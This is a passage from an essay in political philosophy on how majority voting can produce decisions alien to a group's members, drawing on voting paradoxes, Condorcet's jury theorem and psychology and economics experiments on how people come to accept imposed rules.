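Voting directly on the conclusion, which seems the obvious choice for the employees deciding on the pay rise, can make a group contradict its earlier decisions. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they have to decide whether to cut other spending. The earlier votes may require a cut that most members oppose. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit points out that the ideal of deciding by public debate doesn't settle whether to vote on the premises or the conclusion, because members can debate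 the premises and then vote on either.

Other voting rules share this defect. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can meet three modest conditions and always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgements that includes whatever follows from them. The conditions are that the rule works for any combination of consistent individual views, counts every member equally, and treats every proposition in the same way. Groups avoid the problem by giving up at least one of these requirements. They may let a chairman decide, give priority to votes on the premises, or require a larger majority. With four questions, as in the table, a threshold above three-quarters prevents contradictions. The vote against the sacrifice would reach that threshold but none of the votes on the premises would, so the employees would keep their pay rise without an agreed reason.

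Some patterns of opinion prevent the dilemma. Suppose an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all at one end and those who reject it are all at the other. Majority voting then gives the group the same views as the member in the middle. So at least one member can recognise all the group's judgements as her own, whereas nobody in the company can.

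The decision to give up the pay rise is about as alien to the members as a group decision can be. Each employee's votes helped bring it about, but no employee aimed at it, so by Lovett and Zuehl's account of joint authorship it has no author. If a manager tells Ana that the staff accepted every reason for the sacrifice, she can reply that neither she nor any other employee accepted them all.

### A majority that usually loses

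The employees' questions were connected by logic. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe found in 1976 that a majority can be frustrated even when the questions have nothing to do with one another. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, give an example with five voters and three issues. In a very small town it might look like this:

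| Resident | Ban alcohol? | Ban gambling? | Close shops on Sundays? | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Eli | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Faye | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Gus | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Hana | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Result | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | |

All three measures pass with majority support, yet Dora, Eli and Faye, who are a majority of the town, each opposed two of them. If somebody proposed repealing all the measures at once, these residents would vote for repeal and win.

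Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, showed that the paradox cannot occur if the winning sides average at least three-quarters of the vote. The paradox requires more than half the voters to each lose on more than half the issues, so more than a quarter of all votes cast must be losing votes. If the winning sides average three-quarters or more, at most a quarter of the votes are losing votes. In the example, six of the fifteen votes are losing votes, so the winning sides average only 60 per cent.

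Collingswood's repeal also passed with about 60 per cent. Wagner's rule wouldn't protect a town that decided everything by such margins, but the town might still avoid the paradox, since the rule's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Laffond and Lainé proved another safeguard, based on how much voters disagree. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), the paradox can't occur if every two voters differ on less than about 41 per cent of the issues. Dora and Eli differ on two issues out of three, so they don't meet this condition.

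Wagner's rule protects majorities but not a minority that always loses. Suppose that in a larger town of one hundred residents, seventy-five vote yes on everything and the other twenty-five vote no. The winning side averages exactly three-quarters of the vote, so the rule's condition is met, but the twenty-five lose every vote.

Counting lost votes also treats every issue as equally important. If Dora cares passionately about alcohol and hardly at all about gambling or Sunday shopping, she may be quite content. Baharav and colleagues extended Wagner's rule to voters who give the issues different weights, so that each vote counts for as much as the issue matters to the voter.

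They also discuss a partial remedy for cases where voters give the issues the same weights. There is then always a package of decisions that agrees with the majority on issues carrying more than half the total weight and has at least as many supporters as opponents. The small town could keep the bans on alcohol and gambling and let the shops open on Sundays. Four of the five residents would then get their way on two issues out of three, but Faye would lose on all three, including the one on which she was in the majority. When voters weigh the issues differently, such a package may not exist.

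### Agreement about other people's lives

A group may not avoid the trouble in these examples by acting only when everybody agrees. Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) begins with the familiar complaint that majority decision is illiberal. If you would like pink walls, society should let you have them even if most of your neighbours would prefer white. The article shows that respecting unanimous preferences can also conflict with this kind of freedom.

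His example concerns two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, or Lewd does, or nobody does. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's explanation of their motives. Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get more enjoyment from the thought of it corrupting Prude.

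| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

A minimal principle of freedom lets each man decide whether he reads the book when the alternative is that nobody does. Prude would rather not read it, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd would rather read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But under the Pareto principle, a society prefers whatever all its members prefer, and both men would rather Prude read the book than Lewd, so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd". As Econlib explains, the ranking is circular, so whichever outcome the society picks, one of the two principles ranks another outcome above it.

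The conflict arises only if each man cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. If Prude cared only about his own reading, he would rather leave the book to Lewd than read it himself, and the two would no longer agree that Prude should read it rather than Lewd. The same would be true if Lewd stopped caring what Prude reads.

One response is to give such wishes less weight. Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), called them external preferences. He worried that if a government counts them, a man's prospects will depend partly on how much other people approve of the way he lives. In the dry town, a teetotaller who votes for the ban gives up nothing, and her vote is only about other people's drinking. But discarding every preference about someone else's drinking would be a mistake, because a woman whose husband spends the rent money on alcohol has an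 interest of her own in whether he stops.

Robert Nozick argued instead, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that rights settle some matters before any social ranking begins, so Prude and Lewd each decide about their own reading and society ranks only what is left. This removes the circle by denying that unanimous preference should decide every question. Others would let the two men trade. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would prefer that outcome to the one in which Lewd reads it. Sen objected that somebody would then have to check that Prude was really reading, which would be odd in a liberal society.

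Nozick's answer seems better, because the case shows that agreement may be weak evidence of endorsement. Both men prefer that Prude read the book, but Prude sees no merit in reading it, and Lewd prefers it only because Prude will hate it. The problem doesn't depend on Sen's conception of freedom. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* finds a version of it in Pettit's republican theory, in which freedom means not being at the mercy of somebody else's will.

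### The democrat who lost

Wollheim's paradox, from "A Paradox in the Theory of Democracy" (1962), is that an outvoted democrat seems to believe that the town both should and should not ban alcohol. Wollheim pictured democracy as a machine that takes in citizens' choices and produces the group's choice. If the machine produces a ban, a resident who voted against it still opposes the ban, but as a democrat he also thinks that the town ought to adopt it.

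His vote may have expressed only a wish. A man can wish for a drink and consistently think that the town ought to stop selling it. But this doesn't explain someone who voted against the ban because he thinks it unjust. His opinion might instead have been conditional: he opposed a ban unless most people wanted one. Some easy-going voters do think this way, but if everyone did, nobody would have a view to vote on until the votes had been counted.

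Wollheim's own solution was to distinguish two kinds of principle. With a direct principle, we judge a policy by its own features. An example is that the state shouldn't interfere with harmless pleasures. With an oblique principle, we judge a policy by who decided on it. An example is that a town should do what its people choose. Wollheim argued that two judgements that would otherwise conflict are compatible when one rests on a direct principle and the other on an oblique one, provided the principles themselves don't conflict. Similarly, in private life, a woman may think it foolish to lend her car to her brother but still think she ought to, because she promised.

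Critics have doubted that Wollheim's distinction is enough, since the bar will be either open or shut on Monday and the resident has to decide which to support. A common reply treats each "ought" as a reason that other reasons can outweigh. The vote usually weighs more for a democrat, but he might refuse to go along with a majority that voted to expel a family for its religion. The two replies work well together, because Wollheim's distinction explains why the resident isn't confused, and he can decide what to do by weighing the reasons.

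Both leave his original judgement unchanged. To escape the conflict altogether, he would have to decide that he had been wrong about the ban, which is what Rousseau expected the loser of a vote on the general will to do.

### Whether losing is evidence of being wrong

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, gave the best argument for taking Rousseau's advice. His jury theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* lists three assumptions:

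- Each voter is more likely than not to identify the correct option.
- Voters vote for the option they believe is correct.
- Their votes are statistically independent of one another.

The theorem says that the probability of a correct majority then rises towards certainty as the number of voters grows. Suppose each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right. In a group of three, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such voters the figure is about 98 per cent. Even voters who are barely better than a coin can do very well together. If 10,000 of them are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 97.7 per cent of the time. (The encyclopedia gives 99.97 per cent for this case, which is too high.)

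A resident who has lost by sixty to forty needs a slightly different calculation, because he already knows the count. Suppose that the two answers were equally likely to be correct before the vote, and that each voter picks the correct answer with probability *p*, whichever answer it is. The odds that the sixty are right are then *p*/(1 − *p*) raised to the power of twenty, the size of their lead.

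| Chance that each voter is right | Chance that the sixty are right |
|---|---|
| 49% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 69% |
| 55% | 98% |

The loser has a strong reason to change his mind if his neighbours are reliable, but if they are right slightly less than half the time, he should become more confident that he was right. His own reliability compared with theirs also matters. If he has spent years treating alcoholics and is right nine times out of ten, while everyone else is right 51 per cent of the time, he should still think there is about an 80 per cent chance that the majority is mistaken.

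Independence is hard to achieve in a town where everybody talks. If forty-one of the sixty people in the majority voted as the local doctor advised, their votes express one judgement, and the majority has only twenty independent opinions against the minority's forty. Rousseau seems to have seen this problem, since he wanted citizens to deliberate without communicating with one another. The encyclopedia mentions two further objections, that some sections of society may lack information which others have, and that ideological bias affects how everybody votes. Defenders of the theorem have proved versions with weaker assumptions, which allow some dependence between voters. But a member who lost the vote needs to know roughly how much dependence there was, and he can't learn this from the count.

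A majority of competent voters can reach the wrong answer when a question has several parts. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, combined the jury theorem with the discursive dilemma. Suppose a ban is justified only if drinking is doing serious damage and a ban would reduce it, and suppose both are true. If each resident has a 60 per cent chance of being right about each premise, independently, only 36 per cent will accept both and vote for the ban. A large town would almost certainly reject a justified ban, even though a majority would be right about each premise. To avoid this result, voters need a better than 71 per cent chance of being right about each premise when there are two, and about 79 per cent when there are three.

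#### When the question is one of value

The theorem requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Whether a ban would reduce hospital admissions has such an answer, and the man who lost should take his neighbours' opinions on it seriously. But there may be no correct answer to whether a sober life is better than evenings at the bar. If there isn't, nobody has any chance of identifying one, and the theorem doesn't apply.

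Perhaps the correct answer differs from person to person. A vote for sobriety may then be good evidence about the life that suits the voter but poor evidence about the life that suits anyone else. Mill remarked that a majority's opinion about how other people should live is as likely to be wrong as right, which amounts to setting *p*, the chance that a voter is right, at one half. A majority of any size then gives the outvoted member no evidence about how he should live.

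Someone who thinks there are truths about the good life and ordinary people are fairly good at finding them can reject Mill's estimate. On that view, the loser has a reason to reconsider and would be rather arrogant to ignore it. But Condorcet's assumptions also require everyone to be answering the same question. Only twenty-five of the sixty voted for the ban for the drinkers' own good, so the loser can't infer from the result that sixty people think his life would improve.

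Suppose that all sixty did think so, independently, and that he trusts them. He may then conclude that sobriety is probably better for him, as someone might accept critics' word that an opera is magnificent, but he still hasn't seen anything good in sobriety himself. His belief could be a sensible reason to try a sober month, which might lead him to endorse sobriety, but the vote count alone can't. So Rousseau was right that losing a vote can be evidence of a mistake, at least when the voters are answering the same question and have some skill in answering it.

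### How often majorities produce such results

An example with three or five voters proves only that a result is possible. How often it occurs depends on how opinions are distributed, and estimates vary enormously with what theorists assume about that distribution.

If every consistent set of views is equally likely for each member, as List first supposed, the discursive dilemma with two premises arises in 9.4 per cent of groups of three and about 25 per cent of large groups. The workplace example is much rarer. Three employees can answer three premises in 512 possible patterns, and in only six of these (1.2 per cent) every premise passes while every employee rejects the conclusion.

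Small changes in people's opinions can greatly alter these figures. List considered a group of 1,001 members, each with a 20 per cent chance of accepting only the first premise and the same chance of accepting only the second. If the chance of accepting both is 49 per cent, the dilemma arises 74 per cent of the time. At 51 per cent it arises 26 per cent of the time, and at 55 per cent hardly ever. List concluded that the dilemma may well be common, because moderately competent voters produce it so easily. But he acknowledged that it becomes far less likely if a person's judgements on the two premises tend to go together. They probably often do, since someone who thinks that drinking is ruining the town is also likely to believe that a ban would help. According to *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021), it was still unclear two decades later whether the problem matters much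 in practice.

Anscombe's paradox looks rarer. Mbih and Valeu (2016), in *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité aux paradoxes d'Anscombe*, assumed that every way of dividing the voters among the possible ballots is equally likely. With three issues, the frequency approaches 3.125 per cent as the electorate grows. In their simulations with 99 voters, it was about 1.8 per cent for five issues and below 0.2 per cent for eleven. Gehrlein and Merlin (2021), in *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, studied a closely related paradox, in which most voters agree with one party on most issues although majorities favour the other party on every issue. With three issues and a large electorate, its probability stays below 2 per cent. These figures are for imaginary electorates, and the opinions in a real town aren't drawn at random from all the possibilities. Anscombe's paradox could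 be more common in a town that divides evenly and unpredictably on every question, and it can't occur where the same people win every vote.

Evidence from real ballots is scarce, because officials usually publish the result on each question and not the combinations people chose. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, studied a milder problem, in which the winning combination of answers is the one the fewest people voted for. An account of the same research reports that Brams and colleagues examined ballot images from about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County, who voted on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. None of them had voted for the combination that won in the county. This is less alarming than it sounds, because there were over 268 million possible combinations of yes and no, and most were bound to get no votes.

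Three of the propositions give a fairer test, because all were bond issues for environmental purposes and they allowed only eight combinations. The county's voters approved two and rejected the third, so the county adopted an environmental policy that fewer than 6 per cent of them had chosen as a whole. By comparison, 26 per cent had voted for all three measures and 25 per cent against all three. But those who had voted yes each time still won on two measures out of three, much better than Dora, Eli and Faye did.

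## Experiments and surveys on when a requirement feels alien

Counting lost votes can show how often a group decides against its members, but not how they feel about living with the result. People in the dry town may come to like a ban they voted against, or find one they supported oppressive. Psychologists and economists have studied such reactions mostly by giving people a requirement and varying its wording, how certain it is, or who chose it. Many of these experiments are small and brief, and none changes how a whole town lives, but people often react very differently to the same rule when these details vary.

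### From pressure to ownership

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have developed since the 1980s, is an influential account of how people make other people's requirements their own. In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (2000), they hold that everyone has innate needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (roughly, to do things well, act willingly and be close to others). The theory ranks people's reasons for meeting a requirement by how far they have accepted the requirement.

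Four residents might stay sober under the ban for reasons that the theory classifies differently. Ivan stays sober because of the fine (external regulation). Joan has a bottle in the cellar and no fear of getting caught, but she would be ashamed to open it (introjection). Karl thinks drinking was bad for him and sees the point of the ban, so staying sober feels like his own doing (identification). Lena has also fitted sobriety together with the other things she cares about, such as her running and her faith (integration). Only Karl and Lena endorse sobriety. Frankfurt used "identification" slightly differently, to mean wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you.

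Nobody has to watch Joan, so from outside she looks just like Karl, and the town might count her as a convert. But although she now enforces the rule herself, it is still foreign to her. People like Joan can be hard to recognise from a questionnaire. Researchers often treat "I would feel guilty if I didn't" as a sign of introjection, but a man who sincerely values honesty also feels guilty when he lies, so guilt is a sign of introjection only in someone who doesn't see the point of the rule.

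In *Facilitating Internalization* (1994), Deci, Eghrari and colleagues studied what moves people along this scale. They gave students a tedious job, pressing a key whenever a spot of light appeared on a computer screen. Different students received different combinations of three kinds of support: a reason for doing the task, an acknowledgment that it might be boring, and instructions that conveyed choice instead of pressure. Afterwards the experimenters left each student alone with the task and other things to do, and timed how long the student spent on the task.

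Students who had received more support kept going longer. Among students with plenty of support, those who persisted tended to say they had felt free and saw some value in the task. Among those with little support, the ones who persisted tended to say the opposite, which Deci and colleagues took as evidence of introjection. The same behaviour can therefore go with opposite attitudes, so a town that only counted sober residents wouldn't know whether they endorsed sobriety.

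This task is very different from a ban on alcohol, since hardly anyone has convictions about pressing keys. Giving a reason helps people who haven't thought of it, but the man who knows the medical risks and still prefers his evenings at the bar has already heard the town's reasons. Acknowledging his feelings might make the ban less insulting to him without bringing him any closer to valuing sobriety.

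#### Whether autonomy is only a Western concern

Chirkov and Ryan (2001) distinguish autonomy, which means acting willingly, from independence, which means not relying on other people. A daughter who lives with her parents and defers to them may do so willingly, while a man may live alone only because his friends would laugh at him if he moved back home. This distinction is their reply to the possible criticism that the theory presents a Western taste for individualism as a universal need.

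Chirkov and colleagues (2003), in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence*, asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various cultural practices. Some practices were individualist and others collectivist. Some were horizontal, meaning they treat people as equals, and others were vertical, meaning they rank them. The researchers expected people in different countries to internalise different practices, but they expected autonomy, or following practices willingly, to go with well-being everywhere. The results supported this link in all four countries and for both sexes. People had also internalised horizontal practices more than vertical ones.

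The survey suggests that a person can hold a collectivist practice as her own, and that doing so isn't a sign of unhappiness. But it doesn't show that willing reasons cause well-being, because cheerful people may give more willing reasons for whatever they do. It also can't distinguish a woman who sees something good in deferring to her elders from one who has adjusted to having no alternative, as Elster's fox adjusted to going without grapes, because both might give the same answers. Still, the finding about vertical practices suggests that members of a congregation will find it harder to accept obedience as their own value than sharing.

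### Messages that press and messages that explain

Campaigns against prejudice promote a value that schools and employers widely accept, often in commanding language. Legault, Gutsell and Inzlicht (2011), in *Ironic Effects of Antiprejudice Messages*, suspected that such language makes prejudice worse. In their first experiment, 103 non-Black students at the University of Toronto Scarborough read one of three texts. One brochure explained why reducing prejudice is worthwhile and emphasised the reader's own choice. Another brochure urged readers to combat prejudice and comply with social norms against it. The third text contained only introductory information, including a definition of prejudice.

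All the students then answered a standard questionnaire about attitudes to Black people. Those who had read the supportive brochure expressed less prejudice than those who had read no brochure, and those who had read the pressuring one expressed more.

In the second, subtler experiment, some of the 109 students considered statements such as "I value diversity" and wrote about why being unprejudiced was enjoyable and important. Others considered statements such as "Prejudiced people are not well liked" and wrote about their sense of obligation. Average prejudice scores were 3.71 after the supportive exercise, 4.04 after a neutral one and 4.43 after the pressuring one. The groups ranked in the same order on a test of how quickly students associated racial categories with good and bad words.

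The pressuring brochure didn't work quite as self-determination theory predicts. Its readers were about as self-determined in their wish to avoid prejudice as students who had read no brochure (−2.54 and −2.57 on the researchers' index), yet they expressed more prejudice. Legault and colleagues suggest that pressure provoked an immediate urge to rebel. That may be right, but about 35 students in each group is a small basis for their advice that teachers and managers give up pressuring language. There seems to be no direct replication of either experiment.

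#### The same contrast in 89 countries

A far larger experiment compared the two styles of message on a different subject. In *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), the researchers report on 25,718 people in 89 countries who took part online between April and September 2020. At random, participants read a supportive message about social distancing, a pressuring message that used shame and words like "must", or no message. They then answered questions on seven-point scales, with these average results:

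| | Pressuring message | No message | Supportive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distancing because one values it | 6.01 | 5.96 | 6.09 |
| Distancing out of guilt or fear of disapproval | 4.68 | 4.34 | 4.58 |
| Feelings of defiance | 2.79 | 2.79 | 2.54 |
| Intention to keep distance next week | 5.54 | 5.60 | 5.56 |

With so many participants, trivial differences can be statistically significant, so the researchers decided in advance how large a difference had to be to count. Two of the planned comparisons met that threshold. The supportive message produced less defiance than the pressuring one, and the pressuring message made people feel more motivated by guilt and fear than no message did. Neither message changed what people intended to do.

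These results support the claim that people respond better to a supportive message than to a pressuring one, but the difference is much smaller than in Toronto. It was about 0.16 standard deviations for defiance, compared with about 1.3 for prejudice scores in the second Toronto experiment. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) The results don't support the claim that pressure is worse than saying nothing, because defiance was equally low in the group that got the pressuring message and the group that got no message.

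The one exception was among 1,981 people who took part within a month of their country's new restrictions. For them, the pressuring message raised defiance by 0.42 points compared with no message. Perhaps by the summer people had already heard hundreds of messages, and one more no longer annoyed them. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison as a test of their hypotheses, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

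The large experiment isn't strictly a replication, since resenting a message about distancing is different from being prejudiced. The comparison with people who read no message is also imperfect, because those who read a message rated its recommendations, while the others rated distancing recommendations in general.

People's existing reasons for distancing predicted their defiance and intentions much better than the messages did. Those who valued distancing felt less defiant and intended to continue it for longer. Among people who valued it equally, those with more guilt and fear of disapproval intended to stop slightly sooner. This fits the theory, though it is only a correlation.

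People who valued distancing more also tended to feel more pressured into it (a correlation of 0.28). This is hard to reconcile with a theory that ranks people on one scale from pressure to ownership. Legault and colleagues' index subtracts pressured reasons from willing ones, so someone with strong reasons of both kinds can get the same score as someone with hardly any of either. Many residents of a dry town might likewise see the point of sobriety and dread what the neighbours would say if they drank.

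### Certain bans and uncertain ones

Reactance is psychologists' term for the urge to restore a threatened freedom. In an early experiment, Jack Brehm and colleagues found that people rated a record as more desirable after learning they couldn't choose it as a gift. But other research has found that people make the best of what they can't change and come to see existing arrangements as the way things should be. So a new ban might make people value the lost freedom either more or less.

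Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that whether people resist a restriction or come to accept it depends on how certain it is. They told 76 undergraduates that, according to experts, lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more, and another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely take effect. A third group read that the change would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read only the experts' opinion, those told the change was certain viewed lower limits more favourably, and those told it was uncertain viewed them less favourably. Frequent drivers accounted for both effects.

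The students may have taken a settled law as a sign that lower limits were a good idea, and an unsettled one as a sign that sensible people had doubts. To test this, Laurin and colleagues asked 258 residents of the United States about banning phone use by drivers. Half read about a ban in the United States and half about the same ban in India. Americans who expected a certain ban at home said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them, and those who expected an uncertain one said it mattered more, even when the ban was very likely to pass. The Indian ban did not affect opinions in the same way, as it should have if people were only inferring the merits of the policy.

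Nobody in either study actually lost a freedom, and the groups were small, about 25 people each in the first study and 32 in the second. There seems to be no direct replication. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people would accept every restriction that is certain to take effect, and give the example of a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages from now on.

If the finding holds, a resident's approval soon after a final ban is poor evidence that the ban is good for her. The students became more favourable to the lower speed limits before they had driven under them, so they couldn't have learned from experience. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) reports later experiments in which people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but their minds were busy with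 another task. This kind of approval seems to come most easily to people who aren't reflecting, whereas Ronald Dworkin required that an endorsement leave room for reflection.

Reactance also complicates Elster's suggestion to test people's preferences by bringing the old option back. If a town schedules a vote on repealing its alcohol ban, the uncertainty alone may make some residents want to drink more. People may be too favourable to sobriety under a permanent ban and too hostile to it under a provisional one, so neither is a neutral test of their values. Support for sobriety is still better evidence of what residents value when repeal is a real possibility than when nothing can change.

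Resisting a ban is not always childish. *Rebels for a reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) treats reactance as goal-directed. A man who campaigns furiously to save the bar may be defending his friendships, so it would be a mistake to dismiss his anger as contrariness.

### Having a vote

People who choose a rule often follow it better than people who have the same rule imposed on them. This may be because choosing changes how they feel about the rule, or only because cooperative people vote for rules that encourage cooperation. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations.

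They divided 276 students at Brown University into groups of four, whose members played a game in pairs that were redrawn at random each round. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if neither did. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned 10 and the defector earned 60. Defecting therefore earned more points whatever the partner did, and cooperation fell from 32 per cent in the first round to 7 per cent in the tenth.

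Each group then voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's earnings from 60 points to 48. Under the fine, a player earns more by cooperating only if the partner is at least 94 per cent likely to cooperate too, so the fine works only if players are very confident in one another.

After the vote, the computer decided at random whether to count each group's votes. If it ignored them, it imposed the fine or left it out, also at random. The players learned whether there would be a fine and whether their votes or the computer had decided it. Dal Bó and colleagues could then compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but who differed in whether a vote had brought it in. In the next round, the following shares of students cooperated under the fine:

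| Student's own vote | Fine came from the group's vote | Fine came from the computer |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% of 55 students | 58% of 33 students |
| Against the fine | 41% of 17 students | 42% of 31 students |

Students who wanted the fine cooperated much more when they got it through a vote, while those who had opposed it behaved the same either way. The researchers calculated that a fine chosen by vote raised cooperation by 55 percentage points in total. About 36 points came from the fine itself, 4 from the larger share of cooperative people in groups that adopted it, and 14 from having chosen it.

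Players also learn from a vote that others in their group want to cooperate. To see how much this matters, Dal Bó and colleagues ran further sessions with 148 students, in which the computer usually imposed the fine but gave players some information about how their group had voted. Supporters who knew that at least two members of their group had voted for the fine cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time in the next round, well below the 82 per cent among supporters when the vote decided on the fine. The researchers estimate that information accounts for only about a fifth of the vote's effect.

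The students who opposed the fine are the most relevant to the forty residents who lost the vote on alcohol, but the evidence about them is thin. Only 17 opponents received the fine through a vote. Twelve of them were in groups that had split two against two, where the computer broke the tie without telling anyone, so only five had lost to a majority. In some later rounds, opponents cooperated more under a fine that came from a vote, partly because they kept meeting cooperative partners. A later experiment with a similar design found that people who hadn't wanted the new rule responded especially strongly when it was adopted democratically. It is therefore unclear whether losing a fair vote makes a rule feel less alien.

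#### When a vote makes no difference

Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, reanalysed the Brown data with a simpler method. They weighted supporters and opponents of the fine by their shares of the whole population, which corrects for supporters being more common in groups that adopt it. Voting still raised cooperation by about 13 percentage points.

Their new experiment, with 216 students at the University of York, came out differently. Students in groups of three spent twenty minutes adding up numbers, for either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups voted on the method of payment, and a computer chose for the rest. After the same reweighting, students paid per answer averaged 44.6 correct answers if their group had voted for that method and 41.0 if the computer had imposed it. That gap could easily be due to chance. Without the reweighting, the gap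 would have been 6.8 and looked like a real effect of voting, but about half of it arose because students who did well when paid per answer were more likely to have voted for it.

At York, no student's earnings depended on what the others did. The researchers suggest that a vote may matter mainly when people have to rely on one another. If so, the Brown students may have cooperated because a group decision led them to expect their partners to cooperate, without feeling that the fine was any more their own. The extra sessions don't rule this out, since a joint decision may signal players to cooperate even when they already know how many people voted for it. A resident deciding whether to drink alone at home is more like the York students, and one deciding whether to host a party without alcohol is more like the Brown students.

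Other experiments also have mixed results. The survey *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* reports that cooperation tends to be higher under rules that players choose. But it doesn't conclude that letting people choose is better than imposing rules from outside, because many players fail to adopt a helpful rule and then do badly. *A Dividend of Democracy* (2025) reports that accepting a policy by vote seems to make it more legitimate in some cultures but not in others.

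#### Forty-nine villages in Indonesia

The economist Benjamin Olken studied the question in a field experiment, published in 2010, in 49 Indonesian villages that were about to choose local development projects. In each village, a random draw decided whether representatives would choose the projects at a meeting, as usual, or villagers would vote on them directly.

The two methods led to fairly similar projects, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied. They also knew more about the project, expected more benefit from it and said they were more willing to contribute to it. Because the projects differed so little, most of the extra satisfaction probably came from how they were chosen. The villagers had to live with the result, so this is the best evidence here that taking part in a real decision can make it feel more like one's own.

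Still, Olken compared a direct vote with a meeting of the villagers' own representatives, not with a decision imposed by outsiders. The villagers were also choosing something useful for the village, such as a road or a well, and a person whose favourite project loses can still use the one that wins. The man who liked the bar gets nothing comparable from a ban. Average satisfaction could also rise a great deal even if a minority were bitterly unhappy, so it doesn't show how the losers felt.

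### What people choose for others

The twenty-five residents who voted to protect drinkers from their own choices presumably thought they knew what was good for the drinkers. In a 2021 article, *What Motivates Paternalism?*, the economists Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels studied where such opinions come from. Some participants, called choice architects, decided which smaller, earlier payments and larger, later payments other participants could choose from. The architects often removed the earlier payments even when they could have offered advice instead, believing this made the others better off.

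An architect might remove impatient options because she knows that she takes money too early herself and wants to spare others the same mistake, or because she thinks patience is the right way to live and wants others to live up to it. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels found that architects behaved as if they were steering people towards their own ideals rather than removing temptations they wished they could resist. They removed impatient options even when every payment lay in the future and nobody could be tempted by immediate cash. Participants who interfered more in the laboratory were also more likely to support real paternalistic policies.

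Judging by one's own case is sometimes reasonable. An architect who knows nothing about a stranger has little else to go on, and patience with money probably benefits most people. But if voters behave like these architects, a lifelong teetotaller who votes for the ban out of kindness is mostly expressing her own view of how people should live. Her kindness is not evidence that sobriety fits the drinkers' own values, as Ben-Moshe's internal paternalism would require.

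The experiment supports Mill's doubts about majorities that judge what is good for other people, though it can't show that their judgements are wrong. Choosing between payment dates is also a much smaller matter than choosing a way of life. People might be more cautious about interfering with a neighbour's friendships than with a stranger's savings, or less cautious, because they care more about the neighbour.

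### Feeling that a decision is one's own, and the right to make it

These experiments suggest that a group can help its members feel at home with its values by giving reasons, acknowledging the hardship a rule causes, and letting members take part in choosing it. But members' feelings are an unreliable guide to whether the group had the right to impose the rule. The two messages about social distancing made comparable recommendations, and people felt less defiant after the kinder one. A council that replaces a stern notice about alcohol with a sympathetic one may likewise calm some residents without gaining any authority over them.

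People can also feel that they chose something when they didn't. In six of the eighteen groups at Brown that received the fine by vote, the vote was tied and the computer chose the fine, but the players didn't know this. Over the remaining rounds, evenly split groups cooperated 52 per cent of the time if they believed their votes had chosen the fine, and 44 per cent if they knew the computer had imposed it. The difference is too uncertain to rely on, but if it is real, it came from what players believed about the vote, because the computer chose the fine in both cases. A government that announced a false result might get as much cooperation as one that had won the vote honestly.

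Hostility can also mislead. Democratic laws are often uncertain, because a proposal may fail and a later majority may repeal one that passes. If Laurin and colleagues are right, this uncertainty can make people resent a restriction that they would have excused if a dictator had decreed it. While uprisings were spreading through the Middle East, they speculated that citizens rationalise what a regime does as long as it seems permanent, and turn against it once they see similar regimes fall. Contentment under such a regime may only mean that people have given up hope of changing it.

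Members' feelings still have some bearing on legitimacy. On Stilz's theory, a state's right to rule depends partly on whether its citizens affirm their cooperation, provided that they don't do so out of fear or indoctrination. A survey can help to establish whether citizens affirm it, but ruling out fear and indoctrination requires evidence about how they came to do so. Dal Bó and colleagues also point to research on procedural justice, in which people judge the same outcome partly by how fair the procedure behind it was, including whether they had a chance to give their views.

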